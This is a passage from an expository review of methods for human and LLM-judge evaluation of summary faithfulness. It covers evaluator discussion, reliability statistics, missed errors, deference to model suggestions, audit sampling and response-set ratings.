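VeriFact used discussion but didn't test its effect, since no second group settled the same statements in another way. Other teams have also had people discuss generated text, including the experts who discussed story summaries for *STORYSUMM*. But the experiments that isolate the effect of discussion used other rating tasks, so they are indirect evidence about summaries.

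In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann and colleagues had 316 crowd workers label short texts. In one task, workers decided whether a product review was sarcastic. In the other, they had a written definition for deciding whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. The researchers put the workers into groups of three in which one member disagreed with the other two. The groups held two rounds of anonymous text chat, and then each member privately chose a final label or declared the case irresolvable.

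Accuracy on the 25 place sentences with known answers rose after discussion. It didn't improve measurably among workers who only reconsidered their labels, or among those who saw that others disagreed but couldn't discuss it. This suggests that the arguments helped, and not just the second look. But the two comparison groups had only 24 and 26 people, and the team left "irresolvable" answers out of the accuracy scores. If workers used that option on the hardest cases, the scores would overstate accuracy after discussion.

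Groups were less likely to resolve a case when more members attributed the dispute to a vague definition, contradictory evidence or personal taste. Members gave these explanations after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because their group had failed to agree. Groups that agreed were more often wrong when members said the case needed expertise they lacked, so such cases may still need an expert's judgment even after a group agrees.

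Schaekermann and colleagues also tested for groupthink, the tendency to go along with the group. Groups that started with a two-to-one split ended with the majority's answer about half the time, which the researchers take as evidence that their procedure discouraged groupthink. But the other half includes cases that stayed unresolved as well as those where the dissenter won, so the test doesn't show that dissenters persuaded the others as often as they gave way.

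In two studies of sleep recordings, experts assigned each 30-second segment to one of five stages of wakefulness or sleep. The studies had very different outcomes.

| | Face-to-face discussion | Anonymous written exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3 | 36, in panels of three |
| Segments labeled | 1,920 | 10,349 |
| Initially disputed | 29% | 44% |
| Disputed segments discussed | 30 | 4,543 |
| Left unresolved | 0 | 1,667 (37%) |

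In the face-to-face study in *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues let the experts declare a segment irresolvable, but the experts never did. The group's final labels had a kappa of 0.63 with one expert's original labels, 0.50 with another's and 0.02 with the third's. The third expert therefore accepted labels that agreed with their original ones barely more than chance would predict. That expert may have misjudged these segments and been corrected by the others, or the others may have been more forceful. Without a correct answer to compare with, the labels are consistent with both explanations.

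The studies can't show that the meeting created false consensus or that the written exchange revealed which disputes were real, because they involved different people and recordings. The written exchange also gave each expert only one turn, so the first to review a segment couldn't answer what the other two wrote. Another round might have resolved some of the 1,667 segments. The experts' reasons do suggest that much of the remaining disagreement was substantive, since disputes over whether a particular feature, such as slow brain waves, was present predicted failure to agree better than differences in the experts' background did.

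Discussion can also give a different answer from a vote. In the face-to-face study, the final labels had a kappa of only 0.54 with the original majority. Krause and colleagues (2018) compared the two methods for diagnosing eye disease from photographs of the retina. According to Schaekermann and colleagues, discussion in person had substantially higher recall than a majority vote, finding more of the diseased eyes. One would expect this if a single doctor sometimes spots a small sign of disease and can point it out to the others. A wrong verb in a long summary is also easy to overlook and easy to check once someone has found it. But the comparison needs a standard other than the consensus itself, such as a later examination, because consensus labels judged against themselves always have perfect recall.

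Discussing a disputed summary can be worthwhile even if the verdict on it hardly matters. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), people discuss a disputed case and then write a guideline for similar ones. Evaluators who weren't part of the discussion can apply the guideline to later summaries.

Discussion can't supply a fact that none of the evaluators knows. If a discharge note doesn't record whether the patient still has tablets at home, evaluators who debate the risk are still guessing, and they would find out sooner by calling the ward.

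### Why agreement after discussion is not reliability

Reliability has to be estimated from independent ratings, and evaluators' ratings are no longer independent after a discussion, because each person has heard the others' reasons and knows which answer would end the dispute. If a team requires consensus, all the final ratings match, so kappa or alpha will be 1 (or undefined, if every item has the same label) whether or not the group chose well. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated alpha for *LOOMSUM* from the scores before discussion. In the written sleep study, agreement rose by 20 to 30 percentage points over three rounds. The increase measures how far the experts moved towards each other, and a different panel might have moved towards another answer.

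A team can measure the reliability of a discussion only by repeating the whole discussion with different people. Suppose two panels rate the same 100 sentences. Both start with the same undisputed labels for 80 of them, and each panel discusses the other 20 until it is unanimous. If the panels reach the same verdict on 12 of those 20, agreement within each panel is 100%, but agreement between the panels is 92% overall and only 60% on the disputed sentences. The 60% figure indicates how much a disputed label depends on who is on the panel.

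Repeating every discussion would be expensive, but repeating a small sample of the disputed items would be enough for a rough estimate. The crowd-worker experiment had a suitable design, with up to 16 separate groups discussing each of the ten most ambiguous texts in each task. A team with a single panel should at least collect the final ratings privately, so that an evaluator who still disagrees can say so. Comparing the final ratings with the frozen original ones shows how many evaluators changed their minds and in which direction.

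## Errors that agreeing evaluators missed

If the pharmacist, the physician and the nurse had all accepted "will be restarted", nobody would have reviewed the sentence, because there was no dispute to settle. *STORYSUMM* and several later studies rechecked texts that evaluators had passed and found many errors. *Averaging Bias* also found some in summaries that people had labeled faithful.

### Ninety-six story summaries, checked three ways

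For *STORYSUMM* (2024), Subbiah and colleagues had three models summarize each of 32 amateur short stories from Reddit, most of them under a page long. The newest models were GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the error rates are out of date. Ding and colleagues found roughly 6% of sentences in GPT-5's summaries unfaithful, which is a better guide to recent models. *STORYSUMM*'s findings about the people who checked the summaries are less likely to be out of date.

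The team first had four workers from each of two platforms, Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork, label whole summaries. A summary passed if at least three of a platform's four workers called it faithful. The Mechanical Turk workers passed 97% of summaries, the Upwork workers 64%, and the researchers 45%. The Upwork and researcher figures match those published for the 33 summaries by the older models, so the comparison probably covered only those. Evaluators who pass nearly everything seldom disagree, so percent agreement would not have shown that the Mechanical Turk workers were missing errors.

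The team dropped Mechanical Turk and had three groups check all 96 summaries:

1. Three Upwork workers who had passed a screening exercise marked each sentence as consistent with the story, inconsistent or mere commentary, and explained every inconsistency. A summary failed if at least two of them marked the same sentence as inconsistent.
2. Three of the researchers, acting as experts, labeled whole summaries. At first all three agreed on only 46% of them. They discussed every dispute until they agreed, before seeing anyone else's labels.
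3. Three other Upwork workers read a list of possible inconsistencies that GPT-4 had written, stated in writing whether they accepted each one, and then labeled the whole summary.

The researchers then merged the results, counting a summary as faulty if either of the first two groups had failed it, or if the third group had failed it for a reason the researchers accepted on review. Only 37.5% of the summaries still counted as faithful. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

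| Group | Fleiss' kappa | Summaries labeled faithful | Faulty summaries found, of 60 | Faithful summaries failed, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level annotators | 0.85 | 61 (63.5%) | 35 | 0 by definition |
| Experts | 0.27 | 53 (55%) | 43 | 0 by definition |
| Annotators with GPT-4's suggestions | 0.23 | 31 (32%) | 50 | 15 |

The group that agreed most found the fewest faulty summaries. A team would normally accept labels with this group's kappa of 0.85, but 25 of the 61 summaries the group passed were faulty. Its kappa isn't directly comparable with the other two because it measures agreement on sentences, while they measure agreement on whole summaries.

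The kappa of 0.85 may not measure only agreement about errors. In 21 of the 35 summaries that the annotators failed, one of the three annotators had accepted the faulty sentence. If each failed summary had one faulty sentence and no annotator flagged a sentence that the other two accepted, kappa for "faithful or not" would be about 0.74 over 500 sentences. The published figure may be higher because the annotators agreed about which sentences were commentary, or because some summaries had several obvious errors.

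Many of the missed errors are small. In one story, a man turns a woman down and his husband then insults her, but in the summary the same man does both. Only the group with GPT-4's suggestions caught this. Others are more debatable. Only the experts failed a summary for calling a dog "Tomorrow". In the story, the dog thinks this is his name because a woman keeps telling him "I'll see you tomorrow". An annotator who passed that summary may have noticed the name and thought it acceptable.

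Errors may also become harder to notice as models improve. The annotators failed 15 summaries by the older models and 20 by the newer ones. All three had spotted the same faulty sentence in nine of the 15, but in only five of the 20. The numbers are small, and the two sets of models summarized different stories.

Nobody knows how many faulty summaries all three groups missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches, and the same calculation gives a rough answer here. The annotators found 35 faulty summaries, the experts found 43, and 24 were the same. If the two groups had found them independently, the total would be

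35 × 43 / 24 ≈ 63

which is three more than the merged labels contain. But both groups tend to find obvious errors and overlook subtle ones. That increases the overlap, so the true total is probably higher.

### Scoring people against labels they helped to make

Subbiah and colleagues used both sets of labels to test automated metrics. The best was FABLES, in which one model splits a summary into claims and GPT-4 judges each claim. A summary passes if every claim does. The team measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty summaries it rejected and the share of faithful ones it passed.

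| | FABLES | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy on the annotators' labels | 67% | 69% |
| Faulty summaries found | 24 of 35 | 24 of 35 |
| Faithful summaries passed | 40 of 61 | 42 of 61 |
| Balanced accuracy on the merged labels | 65% | 86% |
| Faulty summaries found | 35 of 60 | 43 of 60 |
| Faithful summaries passed | 26 of 36 | 36 of 36 |

The experts scored far higher than FABLES on the merged labels, but about the same on the annotators' labels. The annotators' labels treated 19 summaries as faithful even though the experts had found new errors in them, so the experts lost points for finding those errors.

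The merged labels have the opposite bias. They counted every summary that the annotators or experts failed as faulty, so neither group could be marked wrong for failing a summary. About two thirds of the experts' 20-point lead over FABLES comes from the half of the score that covers faithful summaries. Nobody reviewed the summaries that only FABLES had failed, so any real error that it alone found counts against it. People's flags can be wrong too, as crowd workers' flags often were in *Real-World Summarization*.

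The experts' labels deserve some trust because three people discussed every dispute. Still, the results don't establish how far ahead of FABLES the experts were. The two tied on the 35 faulty summaries that the annotators had found independently of both. In a fairer comparison, reviewers would check the flags from every group and metric without knowing their source.

### Missed errors in medical answers

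In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) looked for missed errors in 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. The answers have no source document, so the study measures factuality rather than faithfulness, and an error is a false or misleading statement. They split each answer into sections at its line breaks.

The first-pass annotators were eight medical professionals, six students training for medical careers and six AI researchers. At least two of them judged each of 1,741 sections that contained claims. Pairs of annotators agreed 85% of the time, although alpha was only about 0.15 because nearly all their verdicts were "no error". The annotators were unanimous on 1,339 sections and found an error in only six of those.

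GPT-5 then checked the sections for errors. The researchers sent 834 sections to adjudication, including some that only one annotator had seen:

| Reason for review | Sections |
|---|---|
| First-pass annotators disagreed | 402 |
| Only GPT-5 reported an error | 389 |
| The answer had a planted error there that neither people nor GPT-5 reported | 35 |
| Annotators reported an error and GPT-5 did not | 8 |

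General practitioners judged all 834 sections from their own knowledge. Online workers who had passed a skills assessment fact-checked the same sections by searching for published evidence. The general practitioners found errors in 692 sections (83%) and the fact-checkers in 596 (71%). A single first-pass annotator had found only about a fifth of the errors, measured against these verdicts.

| Who or what checked the sections | Errors found, by the physicians' verdicts | Errors found, by the fact-checkers' verdicts |
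|---|---|---|
| One first-pass annotator | 21% | 20% |
| GPT-5, the run used to choose sections | 71% | 80% |
| GPT-5, median of nine new runs | 67% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, median of nine runs | 59% | 65% |

The new runs test the models more fairly, because the first GPT-5 run helped decide which sections the adjudicators saw. In the new runs, each model still found about three times as many errors as a single annotator. The medical professionals found the smallest share of errors, 11% to 12%, compared with 35% to 37% for the AI researchers. The medical professionals may have relied on memory, whereas the other two groups had to look up at least one source for each answer. But the groups judged different sections, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

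If only the sections on which the annotators were unanimous had served as the answer key, 2% of GPT-5's error reports would have counted as correct. After adjudication, 90% did.

The true share of missed errors may be lower than these results suggest. The adjudicating physicians knew that earlier reviewers had noticed problems, and the researchers didn't include a random sample of unflagged sections. The physicians reported an error in 65% of their judgments before reading the earlier comments and in another 20% afterwards, when the form told them to assume that the comments were correct. They also counted nonexistent publications as minor errors, although the first-pass annotators had been told not to check references. But even counting only the errors that physicians reported before reading the comments, the share that an annotator caught would rise to roughly 27% at most.

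### Where physicians and fact-checkers differed

The two kinds of adjudicator agreed on 73% of the sections. Only physicians reported an error in 18%, and only fact-checkers did in 9%. In smaller samples, pairs of physicians agreed 81% of the time and pairs of fact-checkers 67%. The two groups therefore disagreed with each other about as much as people within each group did, so expertise and published evidence don't explain all the differences.

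In one case, the chatbot wrote that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, can cause long-term fatigue. The fact-checker found no mention of this on major hospitals' websites and judged it a fabrication. The physician accepted it as a possible complication for some people. The physician's verdict is more convincing, because a list of common symptoms is weak evidence that a rare one doesn't exist.

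The two adjudicators, a fact-checker and a physician, could agree on a label while disagreeing about the facts. One answer gave the calorie needs of people with cystic fibrosis as 200% to 300% of the standard amount. The fact-checker called this an overstatement, citing a children's hospital that recommends 30% to 50% extra for many teenagers. The physician thought that many children need two or three times the usual amount, but also marked the section, which had other faults, as wrong. A table of labels would show only that both adjudicators found an error.

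Cecil and Freedman repeated the exercise on an existing dataset, MedExpert, whose answers mostly had a single annotator. Physicians reviewed 65 sections that GPT-5 had flagged and the original annotators had passed, and confirmed an error in 51 of them (78%). One error concerned how much vaginal bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a prenatal test. Others were trivial or were not the kind MedExpert's annotators were looking for, so the researchers caution against treating the exercise as an audit of that dataset.

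### The cost of suggestions from a model

GPT-4's suggestions helped the third *STORYSUMM* group find more faulty summaries than the experts did, but they also led the group to mark 15 faithful ones as unfaithful. The prompt did not allow GPT-4 to answer that a summary had no inconsistencies, so it had to invent some for faithful summaries. In one story, a woman named Hope lives under a curse cast on her father. GPT-4 suggested that the summary was wrong to call her a victim of the curse, and the annotators accepted this because the father was the target. But Hope also suffers from the curse and says so in the story.

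An earlier OpenAI experiment found a similar trade-off. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to critique chatbot answers and ran it on answers that a first annotator had rated "flawless". In 24% of the cases where the critic reported a problem, a person who read the critique judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, second annotators gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers that the critic had flagged. The critic also reported nonexistent problems more often than people did, and people working with it fell in between.

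It is hard to tell whether an evaluator who accepts a model's suggestion has learned something or deferred to the model. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether a cited passage supported a sentence. Their verdicts matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time when they worked alone, and 72% of the time on other topics, where they saw GPT-4o's verdict first. Another person judged 537 of the disagreements from scratch, and agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original judge about a third of the time. Some original judges had overlooked statements in the middle of a passage, so part of the increase to 72% may come from people correcting their mistakes.

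Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) found clearer evidence of deference in a controlled experiment, reported in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. They had 410 people label the themes in excerpts from community conversations, with or without suggestions from a model. People who saw suggestions were no faster, but they often adopted them, which significantly changed how often each label appeared. Models scored higher when the researchers used the resulting labels as the answer key. Themes are more subjective than factual errors, so the effect may be smaller for a clear mistake such as a wrong date.

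Teams can reduce the influence of a model's suggestions by having evaluators judge first. The annotators for *WhoSaidIt* (2026) recorded their own verdicts on what a text revealed about its speaker before they saw the model's output. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues had a group of models relabel 160 items from each of four datasets. Where the models disagreed with the original label, two experts judged the item independently and were never shown either label. One dataset contained the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues had labeled in 2020. The models disagreed with 39% of the 160 original labels sampled from that dataset, and the experts found that 16.9% of the 160 were wrong.

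A blind review keeps the model's suggestion from swaying the expert, but the expert may again overlook an error the model detected. A team can address both problems by recording a blind verdict first, then showing the expert the suggestion and the passage it is based on. The expert should have to quote evidence from the source before changing the verdict.

### Auditing items on which everyone agreed

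Nahum and colleagues checked only the labels that the models disputed, so 97 of the 160 BBC summaries went unreviewed. The 16.9% is a minimum because it leaves out any error that both the original evaluators and the models missed. Any review that covers only ratings that differ has the same gap, which is why the third reader never saw 36% of the errors in the earlier example of adjudication.

Adding a model as another evaluator catches some of the errors that people miss, but not all of them. Ding and colleagues rechecked a clear-cut label whenever any of five models disagreed with it, so they could still miss wrong labels that all five accepted. In the medical study, neither people nor GPT-5 reported an error in 35 sections where the researchers expected a planted one.

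To estimate how many errors remain, a team has to recheck a random sample of the items on which everyone agreed. Suppose auditors check *n* such items and find no errors. If a share *p* of all agreed items were wrong, the chance of this would be (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper 95% confidence limit:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

For 60 items, *p* is 4.9%, so an audit that finds no errors is consistent with an error rate of up to about 5%. This limit is approximately 3 / n. If the auditors find one error among the 60, the limit rises to 7.7%, and if they find three, it rises to 12.4%.

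The formula assumes that auditors never miss an error. In *STORYSUMM*, the experts found 24 of the 35 faulty summaries that the annotators had found, or about 70%. An auditor with that catch rate needs a higher limit:

| Agreed items audited, with no errors found | Upper limit if auditors catch every error | Upper limit if they catch 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.0% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.4% |

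A limit of 5% can still allow many missed errors. Suppose evaluators check 1,000 summary sentences, find 50 errors and agree that 900 of the sentences are sound. If auditors who make no mistakes recheck 60 of those 900 and find no errors, more than 40 errors could still remain among the 900, so the evaluators might have caught little more than half of all the errors. To show with 95% confidence that the evaluators caught at least 90%, the auditors would have to recheck about 350 of the 900 sentences and find no errors.

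A small audit is still worthwhile because it quickly exposes a large problem. In *STORYSUMM*, 25 of the 61 summaries that annotators passed were faulty. Auditors who caught 70% of faulty summaries would have had about a 97% chance of finding at least one in a random sample of ten of those 61.

The calculation holds only if the sample is random. A model can help a team find more errors by flagging suspicious items, but the error rate among those items isn't the rate among agreed items in general. The team should therefore record errors found in the random sample separately from those found among flagged items.

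Auditors who know that everyone accepted an item may read it less carefully, so the team can mix the sample with disputed items and planted errors without telling the auditors which is which. The share of planted errors that the auditors find estimates their catch rate, provided the planted errors are as subtle as the real ones. For hospital summaries, the planted errors should include open questions reported as decisions. If the audit finds even one real error of that kind, the team should search all the agreed items for others instead of correcting only that label.

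## Keeping more than one acceptable rating

Some disagreements remain after every check. The pharmacist and the physician, for example, might still rate the warfarin summary 2 and 4 for appropriateness after the team has clarified the rubric. The team can choose one of the two ratings, average them to a 3 that neither rater thinks is right, or keep both.

### Arguments for and against a single label

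In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argued for keeping differences between annotators' labels, which researchers had usually treated as noise and tried to remove from their data. Plank objected that this assumes every item has one true label, when people can genuinely disagree and several answers can be plausible.

The argument for keeping more than one rating is that a single label misdescribes an item with two reasonable ratings. For example, if restaurants must "post" calorie counts and the source allows this to mean either on a menu or on a website, a label based on one reading would penalize an automated judge for choosing the other, even though both are defensible. Instructions can cause the same problem. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024) calls a task ambiguous if it lacks the context needed to infer what a speaker meant, and vague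 if it depends on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype".

Fixing the instructions is the right first step toward a single label, and it often settles disputes about faithfulness. But a rule about how certain a summary should sound to a patient only imposes the view of whoever wrote it.

Hospitals have a practical reason to want a single label, since they must either release a summary or hold it back, but they can make that decision without requiring evaluators to agree. From the same set of ratings, one hospital could hold back any summary that a fifth of evaluators reject, and another could follow the majority. Each hospital should set its threshold before it sees the ratings.

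The more serious objection is that treating every rating as a legitimate perspective can excuse careless work. Evaluators do make mistakes, since the *VariErr NLI* annotators later rejected some of their own labels and the DICES team removed some raters for poor work. Anyone who keeps the spread of ratings therefore needs a way to tell differences of opinion from mistakes.

### Forced choice and response sets

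*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical model for keeping more than one acceptable rating. Most rating tasks use forced choice, where evaluators must pick exactly one option even if they find two reasonable. The alternative is a response set, where evaluators mark every option that could reasonably apply.

A response set, which records every rating an evaluator finds acceptable, contains information that a larger panel can't supply. If 100 evaluators must each choose one answer and they split evenly, the panel may consist of two camps that reject each other's answer, or of 100 people who accept both answers and picked one at random.

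In a hypothetical example, 100 people decide whether the instruction "kidney function should be monitored" needs correcting before a patient reads it. The rubric has no rule for how specific an instruction must be. Thirty people accept only "yes", 30 accept only "no", and 40 find both answers reasonable, but everyone has to choose one answer on the form.

| Answers a person accepts | People | "Yes" votes if four fifths of the 40 pick "no" | "Yes" votes if four fifths of the 40 pick "yes" |
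|---|---|---|---|
| Only "yes" | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Only "no" | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Total | 100 | 38 | 62 |

The majority flips although nobody's view of the sentence has changed. The only difference is how 40 people handle doubt, which could depend on a detail as small as whether they have to write a correction after answering "yes".

### From an evaluator's view to a recorded rating

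Guerdan and colleagues write the process as

O = F(Eθ*)

The formula works from right to left:

- θ* gives the share of evaluators who hold each stable response set, meaning the options they would consistently accept when working carefully. In the example, the shares are 0.30 for only "yes", 0.30 for only "no" and 0.40 for both.
- E is a table of error probabilities. It gives the chance that someone with one stable response set marks a different one, for instance after overlooking a passage.
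- F is a table of forced choices. It gives the chance that someone who marks a certain response set picks each option when only one is allowed.
- O is the result, the share of forced-choice answers that each option receives.

If nobody makes a mistake, E changes nothing. With *f* as the chance that a person who accepts both answers picks "yes",

O<sub>yes</sub> = 0.30 + 0.40f

which gives 0.38 for *f* = 0.2 and 0.62 for *f* = 0.8. Now suppose that one in ten of the people who accept only "no" misreads the sentence and marks only "yes". E turns the shares 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 into 0.33, 0.27 and 0.40, and at *f* = 0.2 the "yes" vote rises from 0.38 to 0.41. A second reading might correct those three people. It would do nothing about the 40, who made no mistake.

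Someone who sees only the forced-choice result can't work backward to the opinions behind it. All three of these panels give "yes" 38 votes:

| Accept only "yes" | Accept only "no" | Accept both | Share of "both" who pick "yes" | Total who accept "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 62 | 0 | – | 38 |
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 20% | 70 |
| 0 | 24 | 76 | 50% | 76 |

Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without errors, the response sets can be recovered only if the task is "fully specified", meaning that each response set has its own option. The example has three groups of people but only two possible answers. Adding a "maybe" option would be enough, as long as the instructions tell evaluators to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

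A rule for doubtful cases does less but may be enough. If the team instructs everyone in doubt to choose "yes", *f* becomes 1 and "yes" gets 70 votes. The team can't distinguish the 40 doubtful people from the 30 certain ones, but the result no longer depends on personal habit.

A team can't tell from the model alone which evaluators were careless. Forced-choice answers mix all three influences, and even response sets contain errors, so the team still needs attention checks or repeated ratings to estimate E. An evaluator who marks both options on every item to save effort gives the same answers as a thoughtful one who sees two readings each time. Including some clear-cut items, on which marking both is a mistake, would distinguish the two.

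The model also assumes that E and F are the same for all evaluators of a given item, which Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge may be false. If pharmacists in doubt ask for a correction and physicians in doubt don't, an F estimated from physicians would be wrong for pharmacists.

### Choosing an automated judge

These distinctions matter when a team uses human ratings to choose an automated judge. Suppose the 100 people lean toward "no" when forced to pick one answer, so "yes" gets 38%. The team runs each of two judges 100 times. Judge A accepts the same answers as the people, in the same proportions, but leans toward "yes" when forced to pick one. Judge B never accepts both answers.

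| | "Yes" when forced | Accepts "yes" in a response set |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 70% |
| Judge A | 62% | 70% |
| Judge B | 38% | 38% |

On the forced-choice ratings, judge B looks perfect and judge A gets the majority answer wrong. But suppose the hospital wants to hold back any sentence that at least half of evaluators would accept as needing correction. Based on the evaluators' response sets, this sentence should be held back, and only judge A does so.

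Guerdan and colleagues looked for this effect in 11 rating tasks, using nine commercial models as judges. Five tasks concern summaries: relevance, coherence, consistency and fluency in *SummEval*, and factual consistency in another dataset. The rest cover toxic comments, chatbot replies and whether one text follows from another. Each model rated each item ten times by forced choice and ten times with response sets.

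Guerdan and colleagues picked the best judge according to each of several measures of agreement with people, then tested how well those judges performed in use. One test was whether a judge filtered out the same items that people's response sets would have filtered out. Judges chosen by forced-choice agreement did up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. In an example from the documentation for their code, o3-mini was the best judge but ranked fourth under the standard forced-choice method.

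The size of the effect depends on how often people who pick one answer would also have accepted the other. Guerdan and colleagues call this β, the probability that someone who chose the negative option would include the positive one in a response set. In the example of the kidney sentence, 32 of the 62 people who pick "no" also accept "yes", so β is 0.52. The share of all evaluators who accept "yes" is then

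0.38 + 0.52 × 0.62 = 0.70

When the judges rated the fluency of summaries, β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 depending on the model, so the models handle uncertainty differently.

The evidence about human raters is weaker because the datasets contained only forced-choice ratings, so the researchers simulated people's response sets by trying a range of values for β. They used the same β for every item in a task, although a real panel would have more doubt about "kidney function should be monitored" than about a wrong date. They also used response sets to define success, which favors any measure based on them. The 31% figure is the worst case. In one of the inference tasks, a forced-choice measure selected the best judge, and on average the best forced-choice measure lost little until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. The study shows that forced choice can select the wrong judge, but finding out how often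 it does so in practice will require collecting response sets from people.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend that a team with old forced-choice data collect both kinds of rating for a small sample and use it to estimate F. In their simulations, about 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as knowing F exactly. If a team can't collect any paired ratings, they advise comparing the full distribution of human answers with the judge's instead of comparing majority labels. The preprint recommends Kullback–Leibler divergence for measuring the distance between the two distributions, but the code's documentation recommends Jensen–Shannon divergence.

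The researchers also partly addressed the worry about carelessness. In further simulations with 50 artificial judges, human errors barely changed how the judges ranked when response sets were used, even when errors were common. But the researchers had made the judges differ from people at random, independently of human errors. If evaluators and one judge both overlook "will be restarted", the shared error favors that judge. Errors that leaned toward one option also distorted estimates of how many items had a fault, which is often the figure a hospital wants.

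### Scoring hotel highlights by the share who object

A team with enough evaluators can keep some of the spread in ratings without response sets. *Real-World Summarization* includes a study of 120 hotel highlights, short selling points that a model wrote from longer descriptions. This study was separate from the one in which crowd workers marked errors in the text. Thirty people judged whether each highlight contained a hallucination, a contradiction, both or neither. After the researchers dropped everyone who missed an obvious hallucination planted as an attention check, each highlight had 19 to 22 judgments.

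The researchers scored each highlight by the share of evaluators who reported a hallucination, rather than by majority vote. A majority vote would have treated a highlight that 55% of people objected to the same as one that 95% objected to. The researchers also tested how well automatic measures reproduced the order of these scores. The best measure, a model trained to detect whether one text follows from another, had a correlation of 0.67. Simply counting the words that a highlight shared with the description reached 0.63.

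The attention check removed between 27% and 37% of the judgments, and keeping them could have created false variation. If ten of 30 evaluators choose among the four answers at random, an average of five will report a hallucination, and a flawless highlight will score 17%. The check was easy, so some people who passed it may still have missed subtle errors. Even with 20 careful evaluators, a score of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 72%.

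For faithfulness, it is unclear what such a score means. One highlight in the study mentioned views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai, which is an error however many people notice it. If two of 20 evaluators report a contradiction, they may be careless, or they may be the only two who found the relevant line. A score of 10% therefore doesn't mean a 10% chance of an error. The score is more useful for deciding which highlights to check against the description than as a final label.

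### Letting medical experts differ

In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, Chen, Wen and Zulkernine (2025) had four medical experts compare 246 pairs of summaries by two models from 2023, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. The source texts were patients' questions, answers to health questions, and conversations between patients and doctors. The experts did not have to agree, and for each pair, each expert could prefer either summary, call a tie, or abstain if the content was ambiguous or outside their expertise.

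The experts agreed very little. All four gave the same answer for 19.2% of pairs, and average kappa ranged from 0.04 to 0.24 across the five datasets. Chen and colleagues suggest that the experts applied different criteria or had different preferences. The guidelines asked for one overall choice based on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, so an expert who cared most about relevance could reasonably choose differently from one who cared most about fluency.

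The team then compared GPT-4 Turbo with the experts under several standards. It matched the majority decision on 51.6% of pairs on average, individual experts on 37% to 51%, and at least one expert on 83%.

The 83% counts an answer as acceptable if it matches any expert's, which fits the idea that several ratings can be right. But this test is very lenient when there are only three possible answers and the experts are so divided. A judge that picked answers at random would have matched at least one expert on roughly 60% to 76% of pairs. (This range is calculated here from how often the experts agreed, ignoring abstentions.) The test gets easier as the experts disagree more, so any disagreement added by careless experts makes the judge look better.

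The majority standard has a problem too, because a judge that always answered "tie" would have done nearly as well as GPT-4. The experts' overall verdict was a tie for 48.5% of pairs on average. A tie can mean either that all the experts found the two summaries equally good or that they split between them, and a team should record which.

In about a quarter of pairs, GPT-4's verdict depended on which summary came first. Chen and colleagues suggest that this reflects the varied human preferences in the model's training data. A simpler explanation is that order affected the verdict when the two summaries were close in quality. Most people would call an expert unreliable for changing verdicts in this way, and the same standard should apply to a model. Defenders of single labels worry that appeals to varied preferences will excuse such unreliability.

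The same team did reconcile the experts' judgments about factual errors. Four annotators reviewed 150 summaries together, looking for statements that contradicted the source or established medical knowledge. They resolved their disagreements by discussion and found such errors in 13 summaries. It makes sense to treat errors differently from preferences, because a contradiction either exists or doesn't, while two people can prefer different summaries without either being wrong.

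### Matching the treatment to the criterion

The choice between one label and several depends on whether further evidence could show that an evaluator was wrong.

| What evaluators judge | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness, where the source is clear | One label, decided by checking the source, with every minority objection reviewed |
| Faithfulness, where the source or summary has two readings | A response set, with a note of each reading |
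| Actionability | One label for each named reader, and a response set if the rubric leaves a step open |
| Appropriateness | The full spread of ratings, grouped by the evaluator's role or the assumed reader |
| Overall preference | The share who prefer each summary, with ties and abstentions counted separately |

In the warfarin summary, "will be restarted" should get a single failing label, even if two of the three evaluators accept it. The appropriateness ratings of 2 and 4 should both stay, along with the reasons for them.

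A hospital that keeps differing ratings can still reach one decision about each summary. If it has only three evaluators, it could hold back any summary that even one of them considers unsafe for the patient. A newspaper testing the tone of its summaries could reasonably follow the majority instead, since a mistake would do much less harm.

Response sets work best for yes/no questions and short scales. Two options allow only three response sets, but a five-point scale allows 31, which is too many to estimate from a few evaluators. Guerdan and colleagues therefore reduced *SummEval*'s five-point scores to two categories. On a long scale, an evaluator could more easily mark the lowest and highest acceptable scores, such as "2 to 3", although this assumes that every score in between is acceptable.

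### What to publish

A team that keeps several ratings should publish each person's ratings under a code, so that readers can follow one evaluator from item to item. An average can hide differences between evaluators. On one of the medical study's datasets, average kappa between pairs of experts was only 0.04, but the first three experts had kappas of 0.16 to 0.32 with one another, and the fourth had negative kappas with all of them. These values are imprecise because there were only 50 pairs of summaries, but they suggest that one person was rating differently, not that all four had unrelated opinions.

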